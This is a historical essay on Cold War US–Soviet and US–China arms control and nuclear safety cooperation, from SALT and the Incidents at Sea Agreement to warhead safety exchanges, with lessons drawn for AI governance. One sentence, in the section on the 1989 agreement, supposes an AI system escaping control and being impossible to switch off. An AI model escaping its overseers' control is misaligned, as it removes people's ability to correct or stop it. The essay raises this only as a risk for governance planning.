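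In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the Interim Agreement. But the Soviets began testing missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. Kissinger wanted Moscow to stop testing while the United States kept the MIRVs it had, a position he privately called "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev refused. In November 1974 he and President Ford accepted a very high ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each. Carter and Brezhnev signed a similar treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the Senate never ratified it.

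Military interest in a new technology prevailed, though the Chiefs had powerful civilian allies. Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird used SALT to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that other recent scholars have also found American aims in SALT far more competitive than earlier accounts allowed. Maurer has since recommended a version of this strategy to policymakers. The first rule in NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. MIRVs are an awkward precedent for that rule, because the American advantage lasted only a few years and the Soviet Union's larger missiles could carry more warheads. But nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a MIRV ban in 1969. The Soviet delegation did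 not raise MIRVs at Helsinki, and Nixon had forbidden the American delegation to ask about them.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s the Soviet navy became an ocean-going fleet, and American ships began to meet it all over the world. The Federation of American Scientists describes ships bumping one another and aircraft passing close by or making threatening moves. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*.

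The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in the spring of 1968, and the Soviets accepted in November 1970. John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. Warner was a civilian, but Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that naval staffs conducted the discussions and kept them practical and out of the political limelight. The White House still supervised the work. Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, that the first round had produced a provisional understanding covering all the major American objectives. Warner partly credited the Soviets, who had agreed to postpone issues his delegation was not ready to discuss, mostly about aircraft. After a second round in Washington, Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement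 on 25 May 1972.

Its main rules apply outside territorial waters:

- Ships must keep clear of each other to avoid collision. They must not disrupt the other side's formations or manoeuvre through heavy traffic.
- A ship that is shadowing another must stay far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it.
- Ships in sight of each other must signal their intentions by flag, sound or light, using international codes. A carrier, for example, signals that it is about to launch aircraft.
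- Crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges or launch objects towards them.
- Pilots must approach with caution. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft.

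A protocol of May 1973 extended the protection of the Incidents at Sea Agreement to non-military ships (State Department, *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, 1973). The agreement did not prohibit surveillance. It set no minimum distance in metres because the two sides left that question to a later committee. The United States insisted that it include no rules for submerged submarines.

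The two navies sent complaints through naval attachés, and their delegations met every year to review them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Safety at Sea* quotes Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s. Schoette remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promising to punish the pilot, which Schoette called "unheard of" in arms control. No reporters were present, which probably made the admission easier.

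David Winkler, the agreement's leading historian, writes in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that incidents "dropped off substantially" in its first decade. The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for any precise percentage. Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to Bogart's review, but a list of known encounters does not establish an annual rate. Some incidents still occurred. In April 1980, during Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, the United States alleged six violations in eight days around a single ship, the USS *Harlan County*, and two more incidents followed that month. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and the American naval chief considered postponing the annual review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea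 Celebrations* (2022), but the navies still met.

Nobody can say how much of the fall in incidents the agreement caused. The fall began during a general improvement in relations, which might have made captains more careful without any new rules. The number of incidents also depends on how often the fleets meet, and they met more often in the 1980s when American naval strategy changed. Better evidence comes from single cases in which a complaint changed behaviour. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out, and they did". The agreement therefore probably reduced dangerous behaviour, and it certainly gave officers a quick way to object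 to it.

### Why the navies could agree

The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons, or to tell the other how many it had, so it avoided the problem that had made Ogarkov nervous. Each side could also see violations, since the other ship was usually a few hundred metres away, and the officers who negotiated the rules had the authority to discipline anyone who broke them. A collision threatened both crews equally, whereas MIRVs offered an advantage to whichever side deployed them first.

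Political tension may even have helped. According to a review, Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* shows that navies can cooperate because of such tension, not merely despite it. Prestige was probably another motive for the Soviets. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that the accord raised the standing of the Soviet navy, which now dealt with the US Navy as an equal.

The agreement had a narrow purpose and never addressed why the two fleets were following each other. Holmes (2012) warns against confusing tactical rules of this kind with the settlement of political disputes, a warning that also applies to later proposals for an AI version. But the agreement was useful enough that eleven more NATO members signed similar ones with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The U.S. Navy's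 *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that American and Russian naval officers were still holding the annual review in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

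## 1980 to 1991: risk reduction centres and agreements between general staffs

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the thaw that had produced SALT. By 1983 President Reagan was building up American forces, and NATO was about to install new American missiles in Europe. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* quotes the commander of Soviet missile defences, who called the missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Talks on nuclear arms broke off in November 1983 and resumed only in 1985. But by the end of the decade the American and Soviet governments had linked their capitals through message centres, and their most senior military officers had signed an agreement.

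### The crises of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. That month, the head of KGB foreign intelligence privately told his East German ally that everything had pointed to a spy plane and that the Soviets would not have knowingly fired on an airliner. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert.

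In November NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated moving NATO forces through every stage of alert. Soviet air units in central Europe responded with an unusual alert. According to a 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the departing head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had responded by going on alert. The memorandum led a presidential advisory board to investigate, and in 1990 the board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive republished these documents in November 2025, after the State Department had quietly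 removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its official history.

Miles thinks the board was wrong. He uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders never took Able Archer for a disguised attack and never considered striking first. RYaN, the Soviet intelligence project for detecting a surprise attack, was still in development. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had said two years earlier that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, later could not remember Able Archer, although he thought the larger NATO exercises around it had been dangerous.

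Some Politburo records are still secret, but the claim that the Kremlin nearly started a war now looks weak. The alert among the air units is much better documented. It could have been dangerous even if nobody in the Politburo was worried, because American commanders might have raised their own alert level to match.

The events of autumn 1983 affected people in both Washington and Moscow. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that he and his secretary of state had discussed forming a small group of experts to help in "setting up some channels" to the Soviets. By the spring of 1984 some American officials thought the United States should warn the Soviet Union before future nuclear exercises.

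### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, the Republican who had led the American delegation to the Incidents at Sea talks, already had a proposal. Their working group's interim report, published in 1983 before the airliner was lost, recommended that each side set up a centre to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The two centres would explain actions that the other side could misread, stay in contact if terrorists obtained a nuclear weapon, and discuss nuclear doctrine and forces. The Pentagon's own recommendations at the time were more modest, and included adding a fax link to the hotline.

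Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to explore the idea of risk reduction centres at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and one of the administration's firmest sceptics about arms control, and Robert Linhard of the White House staff led the American side in the final talks of May 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). The two governments signed the agreement on 15 September. The centres would pass on notifications that other agreements required, but would not manage crises or discuss doctrine (Los Angeles Times, *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord*).

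Gottemoeller and Zhukov found CIA reports of the talks in which the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres, including notice of military exercises, and the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. These reports count against the suspicion of several American commentators that the administration narrowed the proposal to give Congress less influence over its negotiations. The Pentagon may well have disliked the broader design, though, and putting Perle in charge did not suggest enthusiasm.

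The Soviet Union put its centre in the Ministry of Defence, while the American one is in the State Department. Staff test the line every two hours. Most messages follow a format that the governments agreed in advance, so the staff can translate them and send them on without asking anyone senior for permission. The American centre also exchanges messages with more than 50 other partners. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov these figures for 2022:

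| Agreement | Messages received | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian strategic forces) | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,561 | 36 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 77 | 122 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches) | 66 | 114 |
| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | 8 | 8 |
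| Service and miscellaneous | 10 | 2 |

The New START messages averaged between five and six a day. A typical one might be a notice that a missile had entered or left service, or that a heavy bomber had moved.

The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its military alert level while the military link in the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert "is not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket and President Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through the Russian centre would have reached those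 officers, which seems likely because the centre was inside the defence ministry. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear escalation.

### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides stopped exchanging notifications under the treaty well before it ended. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Russian analyst Alexander Yermakov writes that the final provocation was having to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was attacking Russian airbases, apparently with American intelligence support. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June 2023, hoping that Russia would resume.

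In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a "good idea", but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reports that an American official, asked whether the two sides had an informal understanding, said "I know of no such agreement". Trump wants a new treaty, and officials want it to include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. In August a source told Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*,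 2026).

Launch notifications have continued despite all of this, because a separate 1988 agreement requires them. After the United States tested a Minuteman III missile on 3 March 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed that Washington had notified Moscow (C4 Defence, 2026). Russia apparently gave notice of its own test in October. The centres therefore still help each side recognise the other's missile tests, but they no longer carry the daily record of where the other's strategic forces are.

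On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Yermakov compares the situation to the mid-1980s, but notes that the ABM Treaty was still in force then.

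### The 1989 agreement between the general staffs

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met Akhromeyev in Washington during the summit of December 1987. Akhromeyev returned in July 1988 and toured American bases. The two men assigned a joint working group of officers to find ways to stop accidental clashes between their forces, and the group drafted the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. Akhromeyev had retired by the time it was finished. His successor, General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed it with Crowe in Moscow on 12 June 1989.

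According to CISAC's *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, this was the first such negotiation that military officers had headed. The two countries had painful recent incidents in mind, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Warriors as Diplomats* mentions the airliner and the killing of an American major on duty in East Germany. Officials told reporters that the agreement covered only unintentional acts by the armed forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, so it would not have saved the airliner.

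The text, which the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989) reproduces, covers four activities by forces operating near each other in peacetime:

- entering the other side's territory by mistake or because of circumstances beyond the crew's control;
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- hampering the other side's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a "Special Caution Area" that both governments have designated;
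- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm.

Annexes list the radio frequencies and standard phrases crews should use, along with signals taken from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. If a crew thinks the other side is aiming a harmful laser at it, it must immediately try to make contact. The other side must then investigate, and must switch the laser off if it could do damage. More serious matters go to the two military chiefs through the defence attachés in Moscow and Washington. A Joint Military Commission meets at least once a year to review compliance.

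The rule on command networks is probably the nearest Cold War precedent for handling an AI incident. A side that notices interference may tell the other, which must stop it if its own forces are causing it. This works only if a commander can find the source and turn it off. Commanders can do both with a jamming transmitter, but they could not turn off an AI system that had escaped control.

### Divisions in Washington and decisions in Moscow

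The general staffs could agree on lasers and stray aircraft with little help from politicians, but not on missiles, which divided the American security establishment. In 1981 Perle and his superior, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, promoted the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Many officials thought Moscow would never accept, and some suspected that the proposal's supporters favoured it for that reason. But the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went further, banning all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

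The INF Treaty was also the first US–Soviet nuclear agreement with intrusive on-site inspection, according to Koch's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. The Pentagon's civilian leaders had demanded inspections at any time and in any place, which was easy to do while Moscow was certain to refuse. Once the Soviets began to accept intrusive inspection, the armed services and intelligence agencies had to imagine Soviet inspectors walking around American bases and factories. In August 1987 Washington cut back its demands, and the final treaty confined inspectors to listed sites.

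The Joint Chiefs supported the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, while General Bernard Rogers, who had recently retired as NATO's supreme commander, opposed it publicly. The Chiefs had been much less comfortable with Reagan's offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years. Earlier that year, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had suggested abolishing them, but after the summit Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan that the Chiefs thought the plan too risky. In this case the civilians, usually the harder bargainers, were more willing than the officers to give up weapons.

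Gorbachev made the largest changes on the Soviet side. He had at first refused deep cuts unless Reagan agreed not to test space-based missile defences in space for ten years, and the Reykjavik summit failed over this condition. According to the Arms Control Association, two of his scientific advisers, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such defences with much cheaper countermeasures. The physicist Andrei Sakharov reinforced their case in Moscow in February 1987. At the end of that month, Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, which made the INF Treaty possible. He also gave up the SS-23, a newer short-range missile that his General Staff wanted to keep. When a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square that May, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister.

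Security officials had done some of the preparatory work before Gorbachev took office. The Nunn–Warner proposal was by then two years old, and the two governments had agreed in 1984 to add fax to the hotline. Gorbachev probably mattered less to the message centres, which required neither side to give up weapons, than to the missile treaty or to the contacts between Crowe and Akhromeyev, which began at one of his summits. In the autumn of 1991 he and President George H. W. Bush announced reciprocal nuclear cuts without negotiating them. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, but Koch regards the extent of the Soviet and Russian cuts as uncertain.

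## 1961 to 1999: sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

American officials and scientists occasionally considered helping a rival control its own nuclear weapons, and sometimes they did so. These cases are the closest precedent for sharing methods that keep AI systems under control. Hotlines and message centres only let each side explain what its forces were doing. Sharing safety methods raises a concern that hotlines do not, because making a rival's weapon safer may also make it more useful.

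### Coded locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs for its weapons in NATO Europe. According to the National Security Archive, American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. President and the Bomb's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* reproduces the papers from May and June 1962 that gave President Kennedy his options and then laid out a crash programme to fit the locks, led by his science adviser Jerome Wiesner.

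An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, so there was a case for telling Moscow about the locks on American nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, did so in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan in December 1962. He disclosed that the locks existed and what they were for, but not how to build them. Because the device was simple, this was probably most of what a competent weapons laboratory needed to know. The engineering was more sensitive, because anyone who understood it might be able to bypass the lock on a stolen American weapon. Soviet engineers eventually fitted their own locks, but it is hard to say whether the speech made any difference, because Soviet leaders had plenty of other reasons to want tight control over their officers.

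The American experience suggests that a lock could have made Soviet weapons more usable. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies because they worried about security, and they kept the halt in place until plans for PALs, the American locks, were under way. The locks made each weapon harder to misuse, but they also removed a reason for keeping weapons away from allied bases. If Moscow was holding warheads in central storage because it distrusted its commanders, a good lock might have persuaded it to move them forward, but if it was going to move them forward anyway, the lock would have been a clear gain for both sides. The effect of sharing a safety device therefore depends on what the rival would do without it, which is hard for outsiders to know.

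China later asked for the technology itself. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), and he passed the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

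Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument for it looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. A better argument for refusing was that newer American locks were built deep into the warhead, so explaining one could have revealed part of the design. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos suspected that China might have got help with PALs from Russia instead.

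### Measuring each other's bombs

The next case concerned verification, but it brought weapons scientists together for the first time. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons without specifying how to check. By the mid-1980s about 160 claims of cheating were on file in Geneva, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American participants. The Soviets wanted to estimate yields from distant seismic stations. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave's speed along the cable gives an accurate estimate of the yield, but the technicians have to work at the other side's test site.

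Negotiators spent a year and a half on this without progress. Then, in September 1987, the American and Soviet foreign ministers proposed that both sides measure the same explosions and compare results, which led to the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country's participants tend to remember the experiment as their own side's idea. In January 1988 an American delegation became the first to visit a Soviet test site, and a Soviet delegation went to Nevada later that month.

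To calculate an explosion's yield from the speed of its shock wave, scientists need to know how the surrounding rock behaves under pressure. The two teams tested rock samples separately and were relieved to find that their figures agreed. They then measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled in an interview with Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that he had worried about exceeding the limit in front of Soviet observers, and even more that the bomb would not go off.

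The measurements agreed well. A White House statement reproduced by the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive, and urged the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. But sensing cables close to a bomb can also pick up classified information about how it works. Engineers from both countries designed "anti-intrusiveness devices" to block those signals while letting the yield measurement through. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had sent two oscilloscopes to Nevada that exceeded the agreed limit and were fast enough to record classified data. Don Eilers of Los Alamos thought he did it to show off Soviet technology.

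The treaty finally came into force in 1990, and Soviet scientists measured an American test on site as late as 1992. Mikhailov valued the personal contact more than the procedures, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and told Eilers that it made a difference "now that I can place faces at those targets". The anti-intrusiveness devices are a more useful precedent for AI than this personal contact, because they let two rivals verify one number without showing each other the rest of the design.

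### Warhead safety with Russia

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Americans began to worry about stolen nuclear material and unpaid Russian scientists selling their knowledge. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in February 1992. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, came home with a list of possible joint projects, but Washington rejected most of them. The first contracts, signed that October, were for basic physics.

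Hecker's two-volume book *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016) collects recollections from scientists on both sides. One chapter, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), explains how they came to discuss the weapons themselves. In December 1992, Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a separate meeting about dismantling warheads. Rady Ilkaev, from the laboratory that had built the first Soviet bomb, named several areas where consultation might help but said it would have to be managed carefully. Los Alamos reported this to Washington but got no reply.

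American and Russian laboratories began working together on warhead safety before their governments had a formal agreement. Roger Hagengruber, a vice president at Sandia, the American laboratory that specialises in weapon safety, set aside $1 million from the weapons budget. The State and Energy Departments gave permission for joint seminars. In July 1993 six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg, and by the end of September the two sides had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. They worked on accident-resistant containers, transport security, risk assessment and the safe handling of explosives. In December 1994 the two governments formally agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security (*The Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety*, 1994).

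Ilkaev said that after the Chernobyl disaster, most Russian weapons specialists wanted technical safeguards that depended less on human behaviour, and that the Americans were ahead in this. The Americans chose safety as a topic partly because they could discuss it in depth without breaking secrecy rules. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's atomic energy ministry, said the professionals knew where the boundaries were. He also insisted that both sides had to benefit, because a one-sided arrangement would arouse suspicion.

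But Ryabev's account also supports the sceptics. He recalled that joint work on computing and physics produced nothing engineers could put directly into a warhead, but had a "positive impact" on the scientists who maintained Russia's arsenal. American officials could reasonably accept this in the 1990s, when a neglected Russian arsenal seemed more dangerous than a well-maintained one. The separate programme to protect nuclear materials grew from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight. Hecker had been almost certain there would be an accident while Russia dismantled so many weapons. He says the relationships between scientists helped avert disaster, but gives as much credit to the patriotism of Russians who stayed in their jobs through terrible economic conditions.

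The wider quarrel damaged these contacts. Hecker had planned to edit the book with Russian colleagues, but after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 they told him they could no longer take part. They let him use the articles they had already cleared with their censors.

### The exchange with China

China's weapons scientists had been cultivating contacts at Los Alamos since the late 1970s, mainly through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited Mianyang, the headquarters of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Yang had advised Hecker to come as a scientist, because as an official he would have to deal with the military commission in Beijing, and Yang said there should be "no mixing".

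Hecker's laboratory had already concluded that China designed its weapons to be reliable and depended on strict handling procedures to keep them safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard which ensures that accidentally detonating the explosive at any single point will not produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that American designers used. His Chinese hosts were interested in working on weapon safety, and he recommended it to Washington along with basic science, nuclear material security and the conversion of defence work to civilian use.

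They also told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests before a global ban, to make its weapons safer. That same week, CAEP carried out one at Lop Nur without telling the visitors. Hecker now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to build missiles with several warheads. Another test in July 1996 demonstrated the safer explosives. The Chinese scientists were therefore telling the truth about safety, but the same series of tests also modernised the arsenal, and American help with warhead safety would have gone to people who were doing both kinds of work.

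Washington never made that offer. The State Department restricted the programme to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Many feared espionage or worried about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The exchange that began in 1995 covered:

- protecting and accounting for nuclear materials;
- technologies for verifying and monitoring agreements;
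- export controls;
- energy and the environment.

Joint projects started in 1997. The most important event was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine equipment into a complete system for protecting nuclear material. Hecker complains that because of the restrictions, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the weapons designers, who had wanted to talk about science.

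The exchange ended in 1999 with the Cox Report, in which a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Some of the committee's evidence came from a Chinese informant who had approached the CIA in 1995 with documents about the W88, a submarine missile warhead. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought China had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than copy American ones. Scholars at Stanford found factual errors in the Cox Report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

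Hecker ran Los Alamos for most of this period and is hardly a neutral witness, but the dates support him on one point. The joint projects cannot have been the source of the W88 information, because the informant appeared two years before the first one. Chinese weapons scientists had also visited Los Alamos in the 1980s, however, and the dates do not rule out those visits as the source. The Jeremiah panel advised against ending scientific exchanges, because they could improve safety and command and control. Congress ignored this advice, and Beijing broke off contact with the laboratories.

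Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In the mid-2000s General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted the US government to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the government to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The Cox Report had humiliated Qian and his colleagues at home, where many people came to believe that they had stolen their achievements. Civilian cooperation on nuclear security continued, and the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there too. NTI held a Track 2 meeting at the centre in July 2026.

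### What technical complexity explains

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his argument that the more complex a safety technology is, the less a government can achieve by describing it. The receiving side needs sustained help from people who have built it, and such help requires trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information. This fits the contrast between McNaughton's speech, which required no Soviet cooperation, and the hundreds of meetings between American and Russian specialists.

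Complexity explains less about the difference between Russia and China. In 1994 the United States signed an agreement on warhead safety with Russia but kept the same subject out of its exchange with China. The technology was similar, but Washington feared Russian weakness and Chinese strength. Ding's account can accommodate this because it includes trust, but that also makes it hard to disprove when cooperation fails. The cases are also few, and the United States was the more advanced partner in nearly all of them. They may be a poor guide to AI if China turns out to be ahead in some safety methods.

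RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from PALs. Contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but American help with safety must not also advance Chinese AI. The second is hard to follow, because a technique that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably would also make an army more willing to use it. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management procedures and incident reporting than technical methods. The risk of exchanging AI testing practices, an option now on offer, would fall between the two. A laboratory can explain how it tests for a dangerous ability without revealing much, but the results would show a rival what its best model can do.

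## Did Cold War security establishments drive or obstruct arms control?

Between 1963 and 1994, security officials wrote some of the agreements between Washington and Moscow, demanded concessions in return for supporting others, and kept at least one idea out of negotiations. Their role depended largely on whether an agreement affected their weapons.

| Agreement | Who proposed it | Who drafted it | Who resisted it | Forces or conduct |
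|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Thomas Schelling, then the US government | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | No known opponent | Conduct |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | John McCone of the AEC (1959); Khrushchev (1963) | American and British officials | Joint Chiefs, until they won safeguards | Forces (testing) |
| ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | President Johnson | Kissinger, Dobrynin and the SALT delegations | Joint Chiefs, over multiple warheads | Forces |
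| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | US government | Naval staffs | No known opponent | Conduct |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Ford and Brezhnev | Both delegations | Senate hawks | Forces |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Senators Nunn and Warner | Pentagon and White House officials, with Soviet negotiators | Soviet delegation, over a wider role | Conduct |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Pentagon civilians | Both delegations | General Rogers; Soviet General Staff, over one missile | Forces |
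| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Both foreign ministers | Negotiators and weapons scientists | No known opponent | Conduct |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Admiral Crowe and Marshal Akhromeyev | Officers from both sides | No known opponent | Conduct |
| Warhead safety exchange, 1994 | Laboratory scientists | Both governments, after the laboratories had begun | Officials in Washington, at first | Conduct |

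Officers or weapons scientists shaped four of the six agreements on conduct. All four agreements on forces needed the backing of a president or a Soviet leader, and the Joint Chiefs wanted something in return for three of them.

Several cases fit this pattern badly. The head of the nuclear weapons programme came up with the basic design of the test ban, and the INF Treaty grew out of a Pentagon proposal, although some of its supporters may have expected Moscow to refuse. The hotline came from an economist and a civilian agency, and soldiers only operated it. The Pentagon wanted more modest risk reduction centres than the two senators did. Of the ten agreements, officers themselves started only the one from 1989.

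### Inspection and its dangers

Arms control agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713. An obvious reason they are rare is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in, but inspectors also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, and their government could use what they learn in a war or an arms race. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learned than comply.

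Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 60 to the state that might cheat, while cheating is worth 100 if it succeeds and 20 if the other side catches it. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 60 on average, so above 50 per cent the state does better by keeping the agreement. For the inspecting state, keeping the agreement is worth 50. Attacking is worth 30 if it knows none of the other side's secrets, but inspections that raise the chance of detection by ten percentage points also reveal enough secrets to make attacking worth 2.5 more. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, attacking is worth as much as keeping the agreement. Both states therefore do better by keeping the agreement if inspections give a chance of detection between 50 and 80 per cent.

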